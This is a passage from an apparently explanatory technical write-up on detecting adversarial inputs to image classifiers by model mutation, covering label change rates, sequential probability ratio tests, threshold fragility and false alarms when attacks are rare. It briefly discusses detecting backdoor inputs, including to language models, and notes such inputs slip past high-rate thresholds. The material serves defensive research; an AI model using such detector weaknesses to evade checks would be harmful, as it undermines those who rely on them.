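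| MNIST, mislabelled clean | – | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR10, FGSM | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR10, JSMA | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.936 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR10, black-box | – | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR10, DeepFool | – | – | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
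| CIFAR10, mislabelled clean | – | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.833 | 0.876 |

Every LCR figure is above 0.9 on MNIST, but only half are on CIFAR10. Excluding DeepFool, which has no baseline figures, a mutation operator comes first in six of the ten rows. nMutant comes first in three (FGSM on both datasets and black-box inputs on CIFAR10), and the Feinman detector comes first on Carlini-Wagner inputs from MNIST.

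This count overstates MMT's advantage, because it compares the best of four operators with each baseline. NAI alone beats the baselines in five rows and GF alone in four. The comparison with the Feinman detector also involves different models and test conditions. The figures given for that detector are identical to those that Feinman and colleagues had published for their own models, and their CIFAR10 model was 82.6% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the GoogLeNet. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels, and their detector also had to avoid flagging images with random noise.

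The table also shows that the ratio of average LCRs is a poor measure of how well a detector works. For Carlini-Wagner inputs on MNIST, NS has a higher ratio than NAI at every mutation rate (18 versus 7 at a rate of 0.05) but a lower AUROC. NS changes so few labels that its clean average is very small, which inflates the ratio. Many adversarial inputs probably keep their label in every NS mutant, and the LCR cannot separate those from clean inputs.

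Two other groups have measured the AUROC of mutation-based detection on different models. In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran MMT with up to 100 mutants as a baseline for their own detector. On CIFAR10 with a ResNet18, NAI scored between 0.917 and 0.998 on six attacks, close to or above the original results. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a VGG16, NAI scored between 0.876 and 0.966, but GF scored only between 0.668 and 0.838. GF had done almost as well as NAI in Wang and colleagues' original tests, so the choice of operator can matter much more on one model than on another.

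Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, made 100 mutants per model by adding Gaussian noise to some layers, and adjusted the amount of noise for each model. For Carlini-Wagner inputs, the AUROC was 0.976 on MNIST, 0.939 on traffic signs, and 0.925 and 0.849 in two tests on face recognition. Backdoor inputs run through the same mutants kept their labels about as reliably as clean inputs did, so a detector that flags inputs with a high label change rate would miss them.

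## From a rate to a decision: the threshold and the sequential test

AUROC measures how well the label change rate (LCR) ranks inputs, but a deployed detector has to classify each input as clean or adversarial. Wang and colleagues do this by comparing the LCR with a threshold. Their detector runs one mutant at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough, because many inputs don't need all 500 mutants. For example, if the first 15 mutants all change an input's label, its LCR is almost certainly far above any sensible threshold.

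### Setting the threshold

Wang and colleagues base the threshold on the LCR of clean inputs. The LCR of adversarial inputs varies from attack to attack, and nobody can measure it for an unknown attack. In their paper on nMutant, the version that alters the input, they add that the clean rate is fairly stable for a given model and that the training data is enough to estimate it.

The threshold t is

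t = ρ × c

where c is the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average LCR of correctly labelled clean inputs, and ρ (rho) is a multiplier that the operator of the system chooses. A smaller ρ makes the detector more sensitive. For neuron activation inverse (NAI) on MNIST at a mutation rate of 0.05, the average is 3.88% ± 0.53, so c is 4.41%. For NAI on CIFAR10 at a rate of 0.005 it is 5.05% ± 0.91, so c is 5.96%. With ρ = 1, these are also the thresholds. The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual images, so some clean images will lie above the threshold.

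### The sequential probability ratio test

The detector chooses between two hypotheses about an input x:

H₀: LCR(x) > t, so x is adversarial

H₁: LCR(x) ≤ t, so x is clean

Here LCR(x) is the rate that an unlimited supply of mutants would give. The detector can only estimate it from the mutants it has run, and it would need an unreasonable number of them to distinguish a rate of 4.40% from one of 4.42%. Wang and colleagues therefore put an indifference region around the threshold, from t − δ to t + δ, where either answer is acceptable. They set δ to a tenth of c.

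The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares the two edges of this region. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it computes

R = [p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ]

where p₁ = t + δ and p₀ = t − δ. The top of the fraction is the probability of the observed label changes if the input's LCR is p₁, and the bottom is their probability if it is p₀. A large R therefore points to an adversarial input and a small R to a clean one. (The subscripts are confusing, because p₁ goes with H₀.) The detector then does one of three things:

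- If R ≥ (1 − β)/α, it flags the input as adversarial.
- If R ≤ β/(1 − α), it passes the input as clean.
- Otherwise it runs another mutant.

In these formulas, α limits the chance of flagging an input whose LCR is p₀ or lower, and β limits the chance of passing one whose LCR is p₁ or higher. Wang and colleagues set both to 0.05, which puts the bounds at 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

*Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) shows why these bounds limit the errors. Any series of results that brings R up to 19 is at least 19 times as probable with an LCR of p₁ as with an LCR of p₀. The total probability of all such series is the chance of a flag, so the chance of a wrong flag at p₀ is at most 1/19 of the chance of a correct flag at p₁. Since the latter can't exceed 1, the chance of a wrong flag is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

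The 5% limits concern the LCR and do not guarantee that the detector will flag only 5% of clean inputs. If a clean image has an LCR of 10%, the test correctly finds that its LCR exceeds 4.41%, but the detector still raises a false alarm.

### A worked example on MNIST

With NAI on MNIST and ρ = 1, t is 4.41% and δ is 0.441%, so p₁ is 4.851% and p₀ is 3.969%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running total that starts at 0:

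- A label change adds ln(0.04851/0.03969) = 0.2007.
- An unchanged label adds ln(0.95149/0.96031) = −0.00923.
- The detector flags the input at ln 19 = 2.944 and passes it at −2.944.

One label change offsets about 22 unchanged labels, because label changes are rare at both p₁ and p₀. If 12 of the first 20 mutants change the label, the total is 12 × 0.2007 − 8 × 0.00923 = 2.33, and the test continues.

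The detector flags an input after 15 mutants if its label changes in every one (2.944/0.2007 = 14.7), and passes an input after 320 mutants if its label never changes (2.944/0.00923 = 319.1). Wang and colleagues note that clean inputs generally take more mutants than adversarial ones.

Most adversarial inputs fall between these extremes. If an input's LCR is q, each mutant adds on average

0.2007q − 0.00923(1 − q)

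to the total. A result called Wald's equation, which Coad proves, states that the average total at the stopping point equals this average step times the average number of mutants. For an input with a high LCR, the total at the stopping point is nearly always just above 2.944. The average number of mutants is therefore roughly 2.944 divided by the average step.

The average FGSM input has an LCR of 54.54% and an average step of 0.1095 − 0.0042 = 0.1053, so it needs about 28 mutants. The average Carlini-Wagner input has an LCR of 27.73% and an average step of 0.0556 − 0.0067 = 0.0490 (calculated before rounding), so it needs about 60.

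### Inputs near the threshold

The test needs the most mutants when an input's LCR is close to the threshold, because the upward and downward steps nearly cancel. At an LCR of exactly 4.41%, the average step is almost zero, and the total reaches a bound only through random variation. The test then needs about 4,700 mutants on average, estimated by dividing (ln 19)² by the variance of one step (8.67/0.00186).

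The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* shows the same effect for other rates. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, a test that compares rates of 0.5% and 1% takes 1,289 observations on average if the true rate is 0.5% and 1,222 if it is 1%, but 1,863 if it is between them. Comparing 0.5% with 10% takes only about 22 observations for a rate in between. A wider indifference region needs far fewer observations, but leaves more inputs for which the error limits do not apply.

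The SPRT is still the most efficient choice. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is one of the two being compared. In the MNIST example, a fixed-size test would need about 5,850 mutants per input to keep both error rates to 5%. The SPRT averages about 2,960 when the LCR is p₀ and 2,770 when it is p₁, and far fewer for typical adversarial inputs.

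The SPRT would always end if it had unlimited mutants, but the 500 available can run out first. After 500 mutants, the total is still between the two bounds if 8 to 36 of them changed the label, a measured LCR of 1.6% to 7.2%. The average clean LCR of 3.88% is inside that range, and an input with exactly that LCR would need about 2,600 mutants on average. Many clean images have a much lower LCR and pass sooner.

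Wang and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, keeps making new mutants until the ratio reaches a bound, so it has no rule for running out of them. It also recalculates the ratio only when a mutant changes the label so, taken literally, it would never pass an input whose label never changes. The standard SPRT, which the worked example follows, checks the ratio after every observation.

With the neuron switch (NS) operator on MNIST, the test needs a rule for undecided inputs. The average clean LCR is 0.89% ± 0.35, so the threshold is only 1.24%, and one mutant leaving the label unchanged is very weak evidence that an input is clean. Even an input whose label never changed would need 1,173 mutants to reach the lower bound. Yet Wang and colleagues report that 94.7% of clean inputs passed. If they used only their 500 mutants, these inputs must have passed without reaching that bound, probably because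 the program treats undecided inputs as clean.

This matters more when fewer mutants are allowed. Chen and colleagues allowed only 100 in their tests of MMT because they considered 500 too many for real use. With the MNIST threshold above, 100 mutants would never be enough to pass an input, and flagging an input would require 19 of them to change the label. At a mutation rate of 0.007 and with the same error limits, MMT detected on average 74.74% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR10 and 44.79% on SVHN (house numbers). The limit of 100 mutants may partly explain why these results differ from the original ones, but Chen and colleagues also used different models.

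### Detection results

Wang and colleagues ran the detector on all their groups of inputs, and the table gives their results with ρ = 1. "Flagged" is the average share of adversarial inputs that the detector caught, and "mutants" is the average number of mutants it needed for them. "Passed" is the share of correctly labelled clean inputs that it let through.

| Operator | MNIST: flagged | MNIST: mutants | MNIST: passed | CIFAR10: flagged | CIFAR10: mutants | CIFAR10: passed |
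|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAI | 96.4% | 74.1 | 89.7% | 90.6% | 86.1 | 74.0% |
| GF | 94.9% | 75.5 | 90.8% | 85.5% | 121.7 | 79.3% |
| WS | 91.4% | 105.4 | 92.9% | 74.8% | 176.2 | 81.6% |
| NS | 83.9% | 145.3 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 303 | 84.6% |

NAI catches the most adversarial inputs on both datasets but also raises the most false alarms. Its false positive rate is 10.3% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR10. If 10 of every 1,000 CIFAR10 images were adversarial, NAI would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 257 clean ones, so about one in every 29 alarms would be correct.

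The ranking of the operators partly reflects where the threshold falls for each. On CIFAR10, Gaussian fuzzing (GF) catches 5.1 points fewer adversarial inputs than NAI but passes 5.3 points more clean ones. The average of the share of adversarial inputs caught and the share of clean inputs passed is 82.4% for GF and 82.3% for NAI, so neither is clearly better. Weight shuffling (WS) averages 78.2% and NS 70.6%. These averages support Wang and colleagues' recommendation of NAI and GF.

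The averages for adversarial inputs include clean images that the model mislabels. Wang and colleagues give no CIFAR10 detection results for black-box inputs because the substitute model for that attack was less than 50% accurate. By AUROC, black-box inputs were the hardest CIFAR10 group to detect for three of the four mutation operators, so leaving them out probably raises the averages. The detector caught nearly all JSMA and DeepFool inputs.

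The test uses more mutants than the worked example suggests. By the same calculation, an input with the average LCR of its group would need between 26 and 60 mutants on MNIST, depending on the group. The mean over the six groups would be about 37, half the 74.1 that Wang and colleagues report for NAI, probably because LCR varies widely within a group. An input with an LCR of 10% needs about 250 mutants, and a few such inputs raise the average more than the quick decisions lower it.

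A more recent test on the same two models supports ranking inputs by the LCR, but not any particular threshold. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) measured AUROCs for the LCR of 0.953 to 0.994 on MNIST and 0.862 to 0.968 on CIFAR10 across five attacks.

### Raising ρ

Wang and colleagues tried ρ = 1, 1.5 and 2 on MNIST and ρ = 1, 2 and 3 on CIFAR10. As ρ rose, the detector passed more clean inputs but caught fewer adversarial ones. With NAI on CIFAR10, the three thresholds are 5.96%, 11.92% and 17.88%. The highest is not far below the average LCR of FGSM inputs, 27.87%. Individual inputs vary widely around that average, so many would fall below the threshold.

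In the nMutant paper, the multiplier depends on the attack the operator wants to catch. It must be small if the attack's inputs are only slightly more sensitive than clean ones, but can be large if they are much more sensitive. The operator doesn't know in advance which attack to expect, so any multiplier is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms.

Raising ρ also changes how many mutants the test needs to reach a decision. Wang and colleagues base δ on c rather than on the threshold, so the indifference region stays the same width when the threshold rises. The two rates p₁ and p₀ then differ less in relative terms, and each label change is weaker evidence. With ρ = 2, p₁ is 9.261% and p₀ is 8.379%, and a label change adds only 0.1001 to the total instead of 0.2007. The table repeats the worked example for the three values of ρ on MNIST.

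| ρ | Threshold | Label always changes | Label never changes | LCR of 54.54% | LCR of 27.73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.41% | 15 mutants | 320 mutants | about 28 | about 60 |
| 1.5 | 6.62% | 23 mutants | 312 mutants | about 43 | about 97 |
| 2 | 8.82% | 30 mutants | 305 mutants | about 59 | about 142 |

Doubling ρ roughly doubles the number of mutants needed for typical adversarial inputs. It hardly changes the number for clean inputs whose label never changes, but greatly reduces it for clean inputs whose LCR was close to the old threshold. For example, a clean input with an LCR of 3.88% needs about 2,600 mutants at ρ = 1 and about 540 at ρ = 2.

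### Running time with stored mutants

With stored NAI mutants, the averages in the results table for adversarial inputs come to about 0.052 seconds per decision on MNIST and 0.026 on CIFAR10, well within the 0.1 seconds that Wang and colleagues give. But a deployed detector would mostly see clean inputs. A clean MNIST image whose label never changes takes 320 mutants, or about 0.22 seconds. On CIFAR10, where the threshold is higher, such an image takes 233 mutants, or about 0.07 seconds. If the detector ran 20 mutants at a time, the MNIST image would need 16 rounds instead of 320, and each decision would use at most 19 more mutants than necessary.

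## Why a single threshold is fragile

A threshold on the label change rate (LCR) fits only the model and mutants used to calculate it. The formula also doesn't limit how many clean inputs exceed the threshold, so when attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false.

### A different threshold for every set of mutants

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the average LCR of correctly labelled clean inputs ranges from 0.02% to 7.28%. The lowest average comes from neuron switch (NS) at a mutation rate of 0.005 and the highest from neuron activation inverse (NAI) at 0.007, both on the same CIFAR10 model. The table gives the resulting thresholds in percent, with the multiplier ρ set to 1.

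| Operator | MNIST, 0.01 | MNIST, 0.03 | MNIST, 0.05 | CIFAR10, 0.003 | CIFAR10, 0.005 | CIFAR10, 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAI | 1.52 | 3.50 | 4.41 | 2.75 | 5.96 | 8.40 |
| GF | 0.87 | 1.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 | 3.64 | 5.00 |
| WS | 1.11 | 3.38 | 4.25 | 1.14 | 2.56 | 3.34 |
| NS | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.24 | – | 0.05 | 1.34 |

A threshold chosen for one mutation rate can fail at another. Suppose an engineer sets it at 2.75% for NAI on CIFAR10 and later raises the mutation rate from 0.003 to 0.007. The average clean image then has an LCR of 7.28%, more than twice the threshold.

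Detectors that alter the input instead of the model have the same problem. For nMutant, the starting threshold was 0.17% on MNIST and 24.18% on CIFAR10. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the model's output for an image with its output for simplified copies. The most accurate threshold on the training data was 0.1147 for MNIST and 0.7423 for CIFAR10, and even with separate thresholds, the false positive rates were 1.73% on MNIST and 20.27% on CIFAR10. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for medical scans that adds noise to the image and still uses one threshold on the change in the prediction. The paper recommends choosing both the noise level and the threshold for each model and each medical problem.

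Recalculating the threshold is quick if clean inputs are available. Running 1,000 MNIST images through 500 stored NAI mutants takes about six minutes. Knowing when to recalculate it is harder, because the inputs can change gradually while the system is in use.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measured this effect in monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. With fixed alarm limits, the false alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across test suites. When a monitor updated its threshold after each successful run, the rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, although it rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift with frequent failures. When the monitor updated after every run, including failures, the share of failing runs it flagged on one suite fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. An MMT detector that recalculated its threshold from unchecked inputs would run the same risk, because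 any adversarial inputs among them would push the threshold up.

### Uneven protection across attacks

Even a threshold measured on the right model and mutants works better against some attacks than others. With NAI on CIFAR10 at a rate of 0.005, the average LCR is 47.75% for JSMA inputs and 21.66% for black-box inputs. Wang and colleagues' confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 16 and 17 points. The threshold for ρ = 3, 17.88%, is almost two standard deviations below the JSMA average but only about a fifth of a standard deviation below the black-box average. It would probably miss few JSMA inputs but a large share of black-box inputs.

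The nMutant experiments on MNIST show what happens to each attack when the threshold rises. Their multiplier, μ, plays the same role as ρ.

| Group | Flagged, μ = 1.2 | Flagged, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| JSMA | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 62.4% |
| Black-box | 78.7% | 64.4% |
| Clean, mislabelled | 69.2% | 54.2% |
| Clean, correctly labelled | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Raising the multiplier μ reduced false positives by 1.6 points, but it also reduced detection by 2.2 points for Carlini-Wagner inputs and 18.6 points for FGSM inputs. The higher threshold may not explain all of the loss, because the indifference region also widened with μ. Averaging over attacks obscures the difference between them, and an attacker can choose the attack that the detector catches least often.

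### A threshold that follows the mean

The false positive rate depends on how many clean images have an LCR above the threshold, which the average clean LCR does not determine. Take two groups of 100 clean images, both with an average LCR of 5%. In one group, 90 images have an LCR of 0% and 10 have 50%. In the other, 75 have 0% and 25 have 20%. A threshold of 6% flags 10% of the first group and 25% of the second.

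The LCRs of real clean images are spread out in a similar way. For NAI on CIFAR10, the average of 5.05% ± 0.91 over 1,000 images implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, more than twice the average. Since an LCR can't be negative, most images must have a very low LCR and a minority a very high one. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (Wu, Michel and Briot, 2019) measured the spread directly on a larger network, InceptionV3, trained on 100 classes of photographs. For correctly labelled images, the standard deviation was between 1.9 and 3.8 times the average, depending on the mutation operator and rate.

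With ρ = 1, Wang and colleagues' formula produces false positive rates ranging from 5.3% for NS on MNIST to 26% for NAI on CIFAR10. Nobody chose these rates, and they can't be predicted from the formula.

The threshold also depends on how many images are averaged, because a larger sample has a narrower confidence interval. The NAI threshold would be about 7.9% with 100 CIFAR10 images instead of 1,000, and about 5.3% with 10,000. Collecting more data would lower the threshold and raise the false positive rate, even though the clean images had not changed.

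The usual alternative is to choose a false positive rate first and then set the threshold from the scores of clean inputs. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceed it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does the same at 2% for models that process both images and text. For model mutation testing, a 2% limit would mean measuring the label change rate of 1,000 clean images and placing the threshold so that at most 20 exceed it. This method, like Wang and colleagues' formula, needs no adversarial inputs.

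A threshold set this way controls false positives only approximately. With 1,000 images and a target of 2%, sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. The estimate also assumes that the inputs in use resemble the validation set, as *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out. Wang and colleagues' clean sample violates that assumption because it leaves out the 9.5% of CIFAR10 test images that the model mislabels. If the detector flagged all of these, the share of unaltered images it flags would rise from 26% to about 33%.

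Fixing the false positive rate also doesn't make weak attacks easier to catch. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022), detection scores for weak PGD attacks fell significantly when the threshold was raised to the 98th percentile of clean scores, while lower percentiles flagged more clean images. The paper uses the 95th percentile. For NAI on CIFAR10, 26% of clean images exceed the current threshold. Limiting that to 2% or 5% would require a much higher threshold, which would miss more adversarial inputs.

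### Errors that the sequential test does not limit

The 5% error limits of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) apply only to deciding whether an input's LCR is above the threshold, but Wang and colleagues' algorithm reports each input as adversarial or normal "with error bounded by" α or β.

With NAI on CIFAR10, the detector flagged 26% of clean images. If it followed the standard test, it would wrongly flag at most about 5.3% of the images whose LCR is below 5.36%, the lower edge of the indifference region. At least 22% of the clean images must therefore have had an LCR above that edge. In most of the false alarms, the test judged the LCR correctly but the image was not adversarial, so running more mutants would not remove them.

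### False alarms when attacks are rare

How much an alarm means depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector uses NAI on CIFAR10, with a true positive rate of 90.6% and a false positive rate of 26%. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags about 91 of the 100 adversarial ones and 25,974 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 288 is real.

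An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is adversarial by T/F, which is about 3.5 here. That is useful evidence if attacks are already likely, but it only raises odds of 1 to 999 to about 3.5 to 999. Across both datasets and all four operators, between 0.35% and 1.6% of alarms are real at this attack rate, with NS on MNIST the highest.

The next table keeps the true positive rate at 90.6% and lowers the false positive rate. This is optimistic, because a higher threshold would also catch fewer adversarial inputs.

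| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 25,974 | 0.35% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 48% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Wang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 clean images is too small to measure that rate, because it would be expected to produce less than one false alarm.

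Security researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless items, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. According to Erbacher, most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and a few get as low as 1 in 1,000. MMT's false positive rates are well above both figures.

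The attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the rate would be higher for a system under sustained attack. False alarms also matter less if each one triggers a quick automatic check rather than a human review. But MMT on CIFAR10 raises an alarm on a quarter of all clean inputs, so it could serve only as a first filter.

### Choosing the threshold from a validation curve

Wu and colleagues replaced both the formula and the sequential test. They wanted to flag images that a classifier mislabels without being attacked. They ran 100 NAI mutants on every image and plotted the ROC curve for separating mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. They then picked the threshold at which the detector was about equally accurate on both groups of validation images, and applied it to a separate test set.

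| Model and data | AUROC (validation) | Mislabelled images flagged: validation / test | Correctly labelled images flagged: validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.887 | 80.2% / 80.6% | 18.5% / 15.9% |
| InceptionV3, 50 ImageNet classes | 0.931 | 87.2% / 94.3% | 15.6% / 18.4% |
| InceptionV3, 100 ImageNet classes | 0.901 | 83.1% / 85.6% | 16.4% / 18.8% |

This fixes the main fault of a threshold based on the mean. The engineer can now see and choose the false positive rate, which moved by less than 3 percentage points between validation and test. The detection rate was less stable in the 50-class experiment, where it moved by 7 points. That model mislabelled only about 47 of its 2,500 validation images, so Wu and colleagues had few errors to use in choosing a threshold.

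The method needs examples of whatever it is meant to catch. Any labelled validation set contains ordinary errors, but not inputs from an unseen attack. A threshold chosen on FGSM inputs would work poorly on attacks with a lower label change rate (LCR).

Equal accuracy on both groups is also an arbitrary target, because it ignores how common errors are. On the 5,000 test images of the 100-class experiment, these rates give about 476 correct alarms and 835 false ones, so 36% of alarms are correct. That share is tolerable only because the model mislabels 11% of the images. If it mislabeled one image in 1,000, the same rates would make about 0.45% of alarms correct.

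Wu and colleagues still chose the mutation operator and rate by hand. For the 100-class model, they compared six combinations by looking at the range within one standard deviation of the mean LCR for correct and for wrong predictions. The two ranges overlapped in all six. They chose the combination with the least overlap, but even there no threshold could fully separate correct from wrong predictions.

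### The objection of Wei and colleagues

In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) replaced the threshold with a neural network trained on how far each mutant's prediction moved. They were detecting backdoor inputs to language models, not adversarial inputs, but they criticized Wang and colleagues' method for relying on a single threshold, which they called "a relatively low-dimensional feature". They added that the choice of its value is "prone to bias the experimental results".

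The remark about dimension concerns lost information, and it applies more to the LCR than to the threshold. The LCR reduces the outputs of hundreds of mutants to one number before any threshold is applied, so no choice of threshold can recover which mutants changed the label or how much their outputs changed.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that other evidence can help. They also measured conductance, which is how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the predicted class. On the 100-class data, the LCR alone had an AUROC of 0.901, a classifier trained on conductance had 0.941, and a small network that combined the two had 0.946. The gain comes from a different measurement, so it doesn't show that the mutants' outputs contain useful information beyond the LCR. Wei and colleagues don't test that either, since they never compare their detector with a threshold on the same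 inputs. They also remark that a simple threshold on the sum of the prediction changes over 100 mutants can separate 100 clean film reviews from 100 backdoor ones.

Researchers can choose a threshold that makes their results look better than they should. Arp and colleagues call this biased parameter selection, which includes setting a threshold on the test data. This criticism applies mildly to Wang and colleagues. They appear to have calculated the threshold from the same 1,000 clean images on which they tested the detector, and they picked the mutation rates that gave a good balance between the two kinds of error. Reusing the images probably made little difference, because one image hardly affects an average over 1,000. Choosing the mutation rates this way may have improved the results more. Arp and colleagues recommend using a separate validation set, which works for a threshold as well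 as for a trained detector.

A trained detector still needs a threshold. Wei and colleagues' network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide which scores count as an alarm. Its false positive rate also varies with the data. For triggers made of altered characters, it was 2.05% on Yelp reviews and 17.70% on news articles.

Adversarial and backdoor inputs also need tests in opposite directions, so a single threshold that flags a high LCR misses backdoor inputs. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) therefore uses two stages. The stage for backdoor inputs raises the mutation rate until most clean inputs change label, then flags any input whose label stays the same.

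### The case for a threshold

Setting a threshold on the LCR requires only clean inputs, whereas training a detector also requires adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues argued in the nMutant paper that defences built from known adversarial inputs usually work only against the attacks that produced those inputs. Their threshold can flag an input from an unfamiliar attack if the input's LCR is high enough.

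A single threshold is also easy to inspect. An engineer can see that 200 of 500 mutants changed an image's label when the limit was 30, and can change the limit while the system is running. Doing the same with a neural network that takes 100 numbers is much harder. Arp and colleagues warn that needlessly complex models are more likely to overfit and give attackers more to exploit, and they advise testing simple methods alongside them. But they also note that a detector that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade, and the LCR is a single feature.

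## Pruned models in place of mutants

Chen and colleagues kept the label change rate (LCR) and the threshold but replaced the mutants with pruned models, for two reasons. Model mutation testing (MMT) can need more than 100 mutants per input, and each takes about as much computation as the original model. Mutants also have nearly the same decision boundary as the original, so an adversarial input well past the boundary keeps its label in almost all of them. The original model typically assigns such an input its wrong label with high confidence.

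Raising the mutation rate doesn't solve the second problem. In the simple model described earlier, LCR = Φ(−m/s), where m is the input's margin and s is the typical shift that a mutation causes. An adversarial input and a clean input with the same margin therefore have the same LCR, whatever s is. A detector needs models whose boundaries move near adversarial inputs but stay in place near clean ones. Retraining can probably produce them, because the training data keeps a new model's labels correct on ordinary images but doesn't make it repeat the original's errors.

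Chen and colleagues call their method graph-guided testing (GGT). It makes copies of the network, removes (prunes) about 95% of the connections in each, and retrains what is left.

### Building the pruned models

A relational graph, a set of nodes joined by links, determines which connections a copy keeps. GGT uses 64 nodes and divides the channels of each convolutional layer among them as evenly as possible. (A channel is a unit that produces one filtered version of the image.) A layer with 512 channels has 8 per node. If a layer has 100 channels, 36 nodes get two each and the other 28 get one.

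In the original network, every channel receives input from every channel of the previous layer. In a pruned copy, a node's channels receive input only from nodes that share a link with it. The average number of links per node is the average degree, k. With M links and N nodes,

k = 2M/N

and the share of connections removed is

θ = 1 − k/N

Chen and colleagues gave each node three links, 96 in total, so θ = 1 − 3/64 = 95.3%. Two successive 512-channel layers have 262,144 connections between them (512 × 512), of which the pruned copy keeps 12,288 (64 × 3 × 8 × 8). The program first multiplies the removed weights by zero and can later delete them to save memory and computation.

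Accuracy fell surprisingly little. Even with two links per node, the average loss was 4.35% on CIFAR10 and 2.00% on SVHN (house numbers), from original accuracies of 93.03% and 95.63%. With three links, the least accurate pruned models reached 85.34% and 91.35%, enough to pass MMT's filter of 90% of the original model's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues ruled out retraining as too slow. Chen and colleagues reply that the time needed to check an input matters more, since training happens before deployment. They left out MNIST because its usual model, LeNet, is too small to give many different graphs.

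### Path length

Graphs with the same number of links can differ in how far apart their nodes are. The average shortest path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. For eight nodes with three links each, this average is 12/7 (about 1.71) if the nodes form the corners of a cube, and 11/7 (about 1.57) if they form a ring in which each node also has a link to the one opposite. Information moves along one link per layer, so it needs more layers to spread through a network with longer paths.

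GGT starts from a random graph and swaps links to reach a chosen average path length. It picks two links, a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b, so every node still has three links. It keeps the swap if the graph stays connected and the average moves towards the target.

Chen and colleagues made 100 graphs in each of six ranges of path length, from 3–5 to 13–15. Graphs with shorter paths gave slightly more accurate models and a larger ratio between adversarial and clean LCRs, but they barely improved detection. The AUROC was at most 0.009 higher for the shortest paths than for the longest, and for FGSM inputs on SVHN the longest paths did slightly better.

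Most of GGT's advantage over MMT must therefore come from the pruning or the retraining. The experiments can't separate the two effects because they include no models retrained without pruning.

### The decision

GGT uses the same sequential test as MMT, with pruned models in place of mutants and a threshold based on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 100 models per input for both methods, but do not explain how they counted inputs still undecided at that limit.

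This limit makes it harder to flag an input. The indifference region extends 10% of the threshold to either side, as in the earlier MNIST example, so the test needs at least 15 label changes to flag an input, whatever the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, the threshold for the neuron activation inverse (NAI) operator at a mutation rate of 0.007 was 8.4%. With that threshold and a limit of 100 mutants, the test needs 22 label changes to flag an input at the limit. It would therefore rarely flag an input with an LCR of 15%, even though that rate is well above the threshold.

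### Detection results

Chen and colleagues compared GGT with MMT on 1,000 clean images from each dataset and up to 1,000 inputs from each of seven other groups. Four of these groups came from the FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, and a fifth contained clean images that the model mislabels. The last two came from attacks that use only the model's outputs. One of these attacks changes three pixels, and the other searches for influential pixels by altering a few at a time. MMT used Gaussian fuzzing (GF) and NAI at a mutation rate of 0.007.

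| | CIFAR10: MMT | CIFAR10: GGT | SVHN: MMT | SVHN: GGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
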